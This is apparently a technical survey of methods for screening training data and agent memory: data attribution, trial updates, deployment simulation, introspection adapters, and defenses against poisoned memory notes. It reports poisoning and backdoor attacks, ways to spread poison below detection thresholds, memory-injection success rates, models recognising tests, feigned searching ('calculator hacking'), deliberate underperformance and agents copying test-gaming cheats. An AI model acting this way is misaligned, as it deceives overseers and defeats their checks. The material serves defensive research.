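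The largest mismatch was in the training algorithm. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient steps, but developers train most current models with AdamW, a version of Adam. The researchers developed AdamW-influence to correct for this. To test it, they left one example out of one training step, reran the remaining steps and measured the change in loss. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and measured changes.

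| Model | Learning rate | Plain-step formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both methods did better with a smaller learning rate, which is the step size. After the correction, most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps that follow the example. In tests on small image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, even at high learning rates.

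Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors on the image classifiers. An operator could use such a formula to decide which scores to trust, but the researchers have not tested it on language models. They have not tested any of their methods on reinforcement learning.

### STRIDE

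STRIDE returns to the regression used for datamodels but avoids retraining the model on each subset. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Assign the training examples to many overlapping random subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a small adjustment, based on the frozen model's activations, that makes its predictions better on that subset while changing other predictions as little as possible.
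3. Apply every adjustment to a test query and record how much the loss changes.
4. Find a small set of examples whose individual effects would add up to the recorded changes.

The last step solves

minimize ½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

Here y lists the changes in loss, M records which examples belong to which subset, and w contains the examples' effects. The term λ‖w‖₁ pushes most of the effects to zero. Without it, the problem would have infinitely many solutions, since the largest experiment had only 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples.

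For models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE's LDS on pretraining data was between 0.16 and 0.18, higher than the other methods compared. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one GPU for the largest model. These correlations are weak, however, and the comparison did not include MAGIC. On four fine-tuning datasets, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40, and an earlier method, AirRep, scored higher on two of them.

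The assumption that only a few examples matter suits an attack with 250 poisoned documents in a huge collection, but it fits subliminal learning poorly, because thousands of examples may each contribute slightly to a trait.

### What this offers for screening

All these methods explain a completed training run. To use MAGIC on new data, an operator must first train a copy of the model on the candidate conversations. Testing that copy measures the effect of the whole batch, and the metagradient estimates how much each conversation contributed. For 10,000 conversations, this would take one training run and one replay, instead of 10,000 further runs that each leave out one conversation.

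The data selection method of Engstrom and colleagues suggests a way to score examples before the model trains on them. They include each candidate in one training step with a multiplier of 0. This leaves the run unchanged, but the metagradient still shows what a small amount of the example would do. For a plain gradient step k, the score for candidate z is

−η a_{k+1}ᵀ∇L(z, θ_k)

An operator could therefore simulate an update on data they already trust, compute a_{k+1} once for each behavior, and score each new conversation with one gradient. The resulting score has the same form as an influence score, except that a_{k+1} replaces H⁻¹∇B and reflects the training steps that would follow.

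Engstrom and colleagues used the method to pick useful data rather than to reject harmful data. Gemma-2B scored 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on a selection from about 270,000 instruction examples, compared with 41.2% after training on all of them. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to robots, tracing how each human demonstration affects performance in deployment to guide further data collection.

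Metagradients can also help an attacker who knows the training data and procedure. Engstrom and colleagues lowered a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by using metagradients to alter a small fraction of its CIFAR-10 training images. The best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%.

The extra compute and storage are easiest to justify for small updates. These updates have few steps and usually a low learning rate, which keeps the error from the linear approximation down, and with a LoRA adapter the operator has to save only the adapter's changing state. In the experiments with Manipulating Data Features, training an adapter for Qwen3-14B took 28 to 42 minutes. At 3 to 5 times that, a replay would take 1.4 to 3.5 hours per behavior, or 28 to 70 hours for 20 behaviors. That is practical for monthly retraining, particularly if a mistake could do serious harm, but not for a loop that releases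 a new version every five hours.

Metagradients are also useful for calibrating methods that need less compute. Measuring an LDS directly takes hundreds of retrained models; Chen and colleagues used 300 for each removal rate. An operator could instead compute metagradients for one sample batch and check which of these methods, such as a gradient dot product or a projection onto a persona vector, ranks the conversations most similarly. The metagradient itself may be wrong for groups of near-duplicates, so the operator would still have to retrain without the group in those cases.

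Even a perfect replay can give the wrong answer when a model learns over several rounds of live use. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out that a replay keeps the later data fixed, so it misses the feedback loop between a model's outputs and its next training data. Suppose a conversation makes an assistant slightly more likely to give risky advice. If the later conversations are held fixed, the conversation increases that behavior. In real use, the assistant might give risky advice more often at first, receive many more bad ratings for it, and end up giving it less.

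Rege constructs a simple case in which the replayed and real effects have opposite signs. He also proves that, in general, replaying fixed logs cannot recover the real effect, no matter how often it is done. An exception applies when the system influences later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the logs cover the actions that the changed system would take. A chatbot's operator knows the probabilities of its answers, but the exception no longer applies if those answers also change who comes back and what they ask.

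## Trial updates: training a copy and testing it

An operator can measure an update's effect by training a copy of the system on the candidate data and testing the copy before changing the live system. This trial update requires no theory of how data change a model, and it captures interactions between examples. Its main weaknesses are that the results are noisy, repeated training is expensive, and it detects only what the tests cover.

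### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an early version of this idea in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They studied SpamBayes, a filter that learned from users' email which words were signs of spam. An attacker could send spam containing a whole dictionary, teaching the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In one version of the attack, these emails made up 1% of the training messages and caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate email.

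Their defense, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message Q in four steps:

1. Draw 20 existing messages at random as a training set T and 50 as a validation set V.
2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on V.
4. Repeat this for five random draws, and reject Q if it does significant harm on average.

The result estimates the counterfactual effect Δ_B of one message, with mistakes on V as the behavior measure B. In a small experiment, the defense caught every dictionary attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails that the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4.

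The tiny training set made the harm easier to see by exaggerating it. Q was one of 21 messages, and it would have had a much smaller effect in an inbox of 10,000.

The defense failed against a more focused attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one future email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them. The validation set has no email like the bid, so training on the spam barely changes the number of mistakes on that set. A trial update of a language model has the same weakness. It will miss a backdoor if no test prompt contains the trigger, and any side effect that nobody thought to test for.

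### Trial updates for language models

For a language model, the operator trains one copy on trusted data plus the candidate batch and another on the trusted data alone, then gives both copies the same behavior tests. If no measure gets worse by more than a set limit, the operator releases the update. Otherwise the operator holds the batch for inspection or splits it to find the cause.

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, but comparing it with the previous version cannot separate a batch's effect from the effect of the rest of the update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why the second copy matters. The original Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, refused 87% of harmful requests. A copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 79%, and one fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice refused 62%. Comparing the last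 copy with the original would attribute a 25-point drop to the harmful advice, but the two copies differ by only 16 points. The test had just 35 requests, so these figures are imprecise.

### Finding a harmful batch by halving

Suppose an update made from 1,024 batches fails a test, and one batch is responsible. The operator trains a new copy on 512 of them. If this copy also fails, the harmful batch is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Each trial halves the number of batches that could be responsible, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so ten trials identify the harmful one. The ten training runs use 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 batches, about as much data as one full update, but the operator has to run the behavior tests ten times.

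This works only if the batches' effects do not interact. If two batches are harmful only together, separating them makes both halves harmless. When the first half passes, the operator wrongly concludes that the cause is in the second and may end up blaming a harmless batch. One more trial, on everything except the suspected batch, would reveal the mistake.

An attacker can also keep the number of poisoned documents in each part of the data below what a backdoor requires. In the pretraining experiments on backdoors, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one and 100 were not. If an attacker spreads 250 evenly over the 1,024 batches, each quarter of the data contains only about 63 and may pass the test.

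If the problem disappears when the operator splits the set, the operator can instead train on the full set with one small piece left out at a time. If the behavior requires two particular batches, removing either one prevents it, so these trials can identify both. They fail if two near-identical batches can each cause the behavior alone. They also use more compute, since testing 16 pieces this way takes 16 nearly full-size training runs.

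Test errors accumulate as well. If each trial is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. For a 90% chance of finding the right batch, each trial must be right about 99% of the time.

### How many test prompts?

Suppose a system misbehaves on 1% of test prompts, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2%. By convention, a test should give a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. Under these conditions, as Kaplan explains, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each copy answers n independent prompts, then

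p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 1% to 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts for each copy.

| Change to detect | Prompts for each copy |
|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

In the coding assistant example, 50 conversations raised the rate of harmful compliance from 5% to 7%. The test set of 200 requests is far too small to detect this 2-point rise reliably. With one answer per request, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 8 points or more.

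Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one, because a model tends to answer all versions alike. Kaplan used 30 questions in six wordings each and calculated margins of error by treating each question, rather than each wording, as one unit. Comparing the two copies' answers prompt by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. In Kaplan's experiments, the AI model that scored the answers caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers. More questions would therefore have improved precision more than a better scorer.

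A useful check is to test the same copy twice. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations on one set of questions, and two appeared to differ significantly between the two tests, as expected by chance.

### Why single examples are out of reach

If the 50 conversations contribute equally to the 2-point rise, each contributes 0.04 points. Detecting that would take about 4.7 million prompts for each copy.

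Even an unlimited number of prompts would not remove the randomness of training. Fallah and colleagues measured two spreads, the lower of which was a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If results vary that much between runs, detecting a 0.04-point effect takes about 14,000 runs with the conversation and 14,000 without it. Detecting the group's 2-point effect takes about six of each. At half an hour per run, those 12 runs take six hours on one GPU. That is feasible for monthly retraining, but to fit within Cursor's five-hour cycle, the operator would have to run them in parallel.

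Kaplan's results varied less. Two copies trained with different random seeds on entirely harmful medical advice differed by only 0.3 points on one measure. An operator should measure this variation on its own system before deciding how many runs to do.

### What to test, and under what conditions

The results of Kaplan's main experiment depended heavily on the test conditions. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and the operator can switch this off. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and then tested whether the copies would turn down money, access or autonomy that their task did not require, a behavior unrelated to the training. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of acceptable answers fell compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

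| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test detected no change until 90% of the data were harmful, although the same copies had clearly changed at much lower shares when tested with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so they need to test both settings. The results with reasoning on are also a reason for caution about halving, because harmful data had no visible effect at 75% of the total but a clear one at 90%.

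An average score can also hide changes in individual behaviors. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, but the overall score did not change. A release rule therefore needs a separate limit for each behavior. However, with 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one, so the operator also needs a stricter threshold for each test or a second round of testing to confirm any failure.

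Another problem is that models can often recognize when they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A copy that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass a trial update and still cause harm in use.

### Replaying real conversations

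OpenAI's Deployment Simulation addresses this problem by using real conversations as test prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Sample recent conversations at random, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehavior, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
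4. After release, make the same counts on real traffic to check the forecast.

The researchers applied it to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so for 7 of the 13. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

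For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, they were closer for 8. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was often accurate. The simulation is therefore most useful when an update changes behavior a lot, but an operator does not know in advance which updates will.

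The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The procedure would also have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, although they established this only afterward.

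Replaying real conversations made the tests much harder to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

An operator could adapt the method to a trial update by having both trained copies answer the same past conversations, excluding any in the training data. Many of the simulation's errors would then affect both copies and might cancel out. Rare behaviors would remain a problem because OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a backdoor would still require a conversation that contains the trigger.

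Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites, and letting an untested copy act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool use and read-only connections, a model asked to identify the simulated transcript was wrong 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

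Most of the forecasts covered only the next answer in a conversation, but some failures take longer to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole task histories before restoring limited access.

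### Can a smaller model stand in for the real one?

Each trial takes less computing power if it uses a proxy model, a substitute that is smaller or easier to train. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether data affect small and large models alike. They trained language models of several sizes from scratch on ten different collections of text and measured their losses on six test sets. Ranking the collections by loss gave much the same order for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models took 175 times less computing power to train. The rankings were similar even on some tasks where the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

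The smallest proxies, which used 370 times less computing power, tracked the large models poorly on two question-answering tests. Agreement was also weaker on some individual test questions than on averages.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to estimate the effects of individual training images. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled images, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the proxy was up to 1,000 times smaller than the target classifier. The proxy's estimates were therefore nearly as good as the target's, but neither set was accurate. The researchers attribute the low scores partly to the attribution method and partly to randomness in retraining.

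These experiments compared whole collections of text and measured prediction error, but an operator usually wants to know whether one batch will change a specific behavior. DSSE-1 provides more direct evidence, because many of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found with a small model also appeared in larger models and other model families. But DSSE-1 includes only datasets that affected the small model, so it provides no evidence about side effects that appear only in larger ones. According to Kaplan, earlier work on harmful medical advice found much weaker effects in a model with 8 billion weights than in one with 32 billion. An operator therefore has good reason to hold a batch that fails a proxy trial, but passing the trial is weak evidence that a batch is safe.

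### Asking the trained copy what changed

Even a large test set measures only the behaviors someone chose to include. If a trained copy could describe how its behavior had changed, the operator would know what else to test.

Asking a model to predict its own behavior does not work well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual behavior. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28. Models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

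Training can improve these reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to give each a known behavior, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its behavior when asked. An operator could attach the same adapter to a new copy after a trial update.

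The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors they were trained not to admit. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter also helped detect attacks that used encrypted training data, which a content filter could not read. With five guesses, the method identified the resulting willingness to answer harmful requests in 58% of trials.

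The adapter also gives false reports. For two models that were deliberately underperforming, it reported this in 33% of answers, but it also did so in 16% of answers from models that were not. For a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, it identified 16 of the 52 ways the model did this, but never the overall goal behind them.

An operator screening ordinary data is more concerned with unintended changes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face and measured how each had changed in 13 areas of safety. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table compares their best adapter's accuracy on models it had not seen with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

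| Test | Base model | Adapter | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar safety areas | Qwen3-14B | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Familiar safety areas | Gemma3-12B | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| New safety areas | Qwen3-14B | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| New safety areas | Gemma3-12B | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The advantage is small, and it almost disappears for Gemma in new areas, where the reports would be most useful. A simple classifier that reads the model's activations was sometimes at least as accurate, although it cannot describe the change in words.

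Reports may also go out of date as a system keeps learning. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behavior changed that behavior, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, largely avoided this problem by penalizing changes in behavior while they trained models to explain their answers. The models learned to predict, for example, whether an answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. When further training alongside the explanation training shifted how the models responded to hints or harmful requests, their explanations shifted too, without new labels. In one set of experiments, this happened only when the explanations used for training matched the model's current behavior at least about 70% of the time. Each model learned to explain only one narrow kind of decision,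 so an operator cannot yet use the method to find a side effect in an area that nobody chose in advance.

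## Screening what an agent writes to its memory

An agent's notes change its later behavior without changing its weights, so an operator can test a note without training a copy of the model. Notes are also readable, so the operator can inspect and delete them one by one.

### How a note changes behavior

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a cycle that an agent with memory repeats in every session:

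1. When a request arrives, the memory system searches the store for relevant notes.
2. It adds the notes it finds to the prompt, along with the request.
3. The agent carries out the task, reading emails, web pages and other tool results along the way.
4. After the session, the memory system turns a record of what happened into new notes, and may merge or rewrite old ones.

Suppose a user asks for an invoice as a PDF, and the system saves the note "The user prefers invoices as PDFs." When the user requests another invoice months later, a memory search finds the note and the agent produces a PDF.

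*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that systems decide to save a note. In ChatGPT and similar assistants, the model calls a memory tool when it decides that something is worth keeping. In other systems, such as Mem0, a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to keep. Mem0 stores short facts, A-MEM stores linked notes, and Graphiti stores a network of people, things and relations. Many systems retrieve the notes whose meaning is closest to the request, but some put every note in the prompt.

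### Measuring the effect of a note

For a note n and an existing memory store M, the counterfactual effect is

Δ_B(n) = E[B(θ, M ∪ {n})] − E[B(θ, M)]

The operator runs the same tasks with and without the note and compares the behavior measure B. The weights θ are the same in both cases, so the randomness of training does not affect the result.

At the Claude Opus 4.8 prices given earlier, a 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs about 2.25 cents. Detecting a rise in misbehavior from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts with the note and 2,300 without it, which cost about $104 in total. The operator can reuse the answers generated without the note when testing other notes. Agent tasks with many steps would cost more.

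Choosing the right tasks can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose the system retrieves a note for one task in 100, and the note then raises the rate of misbehavior from 1% to 51%. Over all tasks, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%, and detecting that increase takes about 7,700 tasks per condition. If the operator first searches past tasks for ones where the system would retrieve the note, about ten per condition are enough. Finding ten means searching about 1,000 tasks, but a search takes far less compute than an agent run.

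*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a direct test of this kind. The researchers stopped agents at the point where they had to continue from their saved files, then ran each task three ways. Compared with leaving the notes intact, erasing them lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points.

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests a correction before saving it. When an action fails, the method tries up to four small edits from a copy of the same starting state, and a program such as a test suite or proof checker scores the results. The method saves an edit only if it improves the score by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a database query for people aged at least 18 might wrongly use "> 18". If "≥ 18" gives the right result, the method saves the correction with the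 condition that the request must include the boundary value.

Across four kinds of task, saving tested corrections raised the scores of two standard agent designs by 18.5 and 8.2 points, while saving untested advice raised them by only 5.2 and 2.1. The method works only when a program can score the result and the operator can copy the starting state, so it suits coding better than, say, advising a user.

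### What these tests can miss

A correct note can still do harm on a different task, and a test on the original task would not reveal it. Pu and colleagues gave agents requests that looked like earlier ones but needed a different answer, such as a query for people strictly above 18. Using memory made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when the researchers removed the stored conditions.

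A note can also go unused most of the time. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments with false notes about users' preferences and beliefs, one memory system retrieved the notes for 90% to 95% of related requests but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. A random set of test tasks could easily include none that lead the system to retrieve the note.

Notes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. An agent might have one note that drafts belong in a certain folder, and another that the folder's contents go to a partner company every night. Together, these notes could lead it to leak a confidential draft. A store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs, far too many to test separately. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defenses applied when a note is written are much less effective against attacks more complex than direct corruption, including notes that work in combination or take effect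 only after a trigger.

Even the order of the records can affect a system's decisions. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of small memory systems. The two systems in each pair made the same decisions as each other when given the original history, and also when given no history. Rearranging the records without editing them changed 54% to 80% of one system's decisions in each pair and none of the other's. A test that compares decisions with and without the stored history may therefore stop being valid after the operator merges or reorganizes the store.

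Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects either, because an agent that acts on the note may record the action in new notes. Yang and colleagues planted a harmful instruction in the memory system A-MEM, using wording they had refined to be more effective. Of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction, 63% retrieved at least one copy written after the original.

### Who can poison a memory store

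According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), many earlier attacks required direct access to the memory store or the user's account. More recent studies assume the attacker has much less access. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the attacker's only action is to alter one tool result, such as an email or document the agent reads. The table shows the results for the refined instructions when the agent used GPT-5.6 Luna. The last two columns give the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

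| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Later sessions that retrieved it | Trials affected | Trials affected, unrefined wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 71.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 66.7% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 50.5% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 39.8% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.1% | 24.7% |

Graphiti stored the instruction every time but often failed to retrieve it, so the storage rate alone is a poor measure of risk. The memory stores in these tests were also nearly empty. In a separate test with tasks from several fields, the researchers first added about 50 harmless conversations to memory. The attack then affected no later sessions with Letta but still affected 45.2% of trials with Memora.

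Pulipaka and colleagues also assume the attacker controls only a document or web page the assistant reads. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a particular site. An operator reading the saved note could easily mistake it for a real preference, because nothing in its text shows that it came from a document instead of the user. Keeping each record's source, as Pu and colleagues recommend, would help.

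When the assistant retrieved the false note for a related request, the note influenced 60% to 89% of agent tasks, depending on the model. Across all stages, from storing the note to using it, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks and 41% to 74% of related conversations. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note 24 times, and Kimi 22 times. These attacks had already worked in the main experiments, so the results confirm that the danger exists in real products but do not measure how often attacks would succeed in general.

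Agents often trust what they find in memory. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that most models rarely scrutinized planted memories as carefully as new outside information, although Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant.

### Defenses against poisoned notes

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues tested defenses designed for memory. One instructs the assistant not to save memories in response to instructions in outside content, and an automatic search improved its wording. Another combines a simpler instruction with tags that mark outside content as untrusted. The table shows how often models with a memory tool saved false notes about preferences and beliefs. In the last two columns, the attacker had adapted to the defense.

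| Model | No defense | Improved instruction | Instruction and tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

Neither defense worked well on every model. The improved instruction had looked much better against the original attack, which succeeded only 6.2% of the time on Kimi. Operators therefore have to test a defense on their own model, against an attacker who knows about the defense.

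Pulipaka and colleagues also used a language model to scan documents before the assistant read them. The best scanner found and marked the planted text with a localization score above 0.96. In practice, it would also need to keep false alarms low, since most documents are harmless.

Some admission systems try to save only useful notes, which is a different problem from blocking poisoned ones. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each candidate note with simple rules and an LLM's judgment of its usefulness. On a test of long conversations, its method achieved an F1 score of 0.583 out of 1. F1 combines the share of saved notes that deserved saving with the share of deserving notes that the system saved. *When Agents Remember Too Much* points out that this method does not address poisoning. A false preference may look just as useful as a real one.

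### Shared stores and cheating among agents

When several agents share a memory store, one bad note can affect them all. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that the note can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the store. Screening the store may not be enough, since *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed on harmful goals through shared files when their memory tool was off.

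*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) measured how cheating spreads among agents that can see one another's work. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules told them not to write code just to satisfy a test. Working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' last submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

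This result concerns behavior that agents observed in a live record, not notes stored in memory. When new agents took over with only a previous agent's written notes, 39% cheated on a new problem if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen no cheat. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in shared memory would have a lasting effect. The main experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

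An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Operators of a shared memory store should therefore be wary of leaving rejected notes where agents can read them, though Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats would stop cheating from spreading.

### LiSA: turning failure reports into rules

LiSA, short for Lifelong Safety Adaptation, is a design for learning from user reports without changing weights. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, apply it to a guardrail, a model that decides whether to allow or refuse an agent's proposed action. The design has five steps:

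1. During the day, the guardrail makes decisions and users report some of its mistakes.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger model turns the new reports into at most three general rules. Each rule recommends allowing or refusing a type of action.
3. The system merges similar rules and adds up the reports that support or contradict each one.
4. It also groups similar past cases. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" decisions, the system writes narrower local rules that describe how the two kinds of case differ.
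5. For each new request, it retrieves relevant rules and adds them to the guardrail's prompt, but it uses a general rule only if there is enough evidence for it.

One general rule lets people in confidential jobs share public information, such as a conference schedule. Local rules cover finer distinctions, for example between mentioning that a friend attended a public lecture and revealing that the friend attended a fringe group's event.

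To weigh the evidence, LiSA treats a rule's accuracy as unknown and calculates a cautious estimate of it:

confidence = the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

Here s is the number of supporting reports and c the number of contradicting ones. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is given those numbers, assuming all accuracies were equally likely at the start. LiSA uses the rule if its confidence is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1/(1 + s)). One report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so a rule needs five supporting reports. With one contradiction, it needs seven. A simple accuracy rate would give a perfect score to a rule with one supporting report and no contradictions.

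Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail model. The only reports in the simulation were of the guardrail's own mistakes. The table shows the average F1 score for "allow" and "refuse" decisions on the last day, with some of the reports mislabeled.

| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
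|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Individual past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With accurate reports, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score to 0.931, so general rules account for most of the gain over having no memory, and local rules add a smaller improvement. The evidence threshold protects against bad reports. Removing it barely changed the score when reports were accurate, but lowered it from 0.917 to 0.854 when 20% of the labels were wrong.

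Writing the rules took an average of 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per report, which would cost about 6 cents at Opus 4.8 prices. Having the small guardrail model write the rules too would cost less, but it lowered the score to 0.915.

The researchers chose the wrong labels at random, whereas an attacker would aim false reports at a particular rule, and five reports from five accounts could be enough. LiSA also credits a new rule with every report from that day that has the same label, whatever its subject. If a day's reports are seven corrections to "allow" and one to "refuse", a new "allow" rule passes the threshold at once, even if only one report was about its subject.

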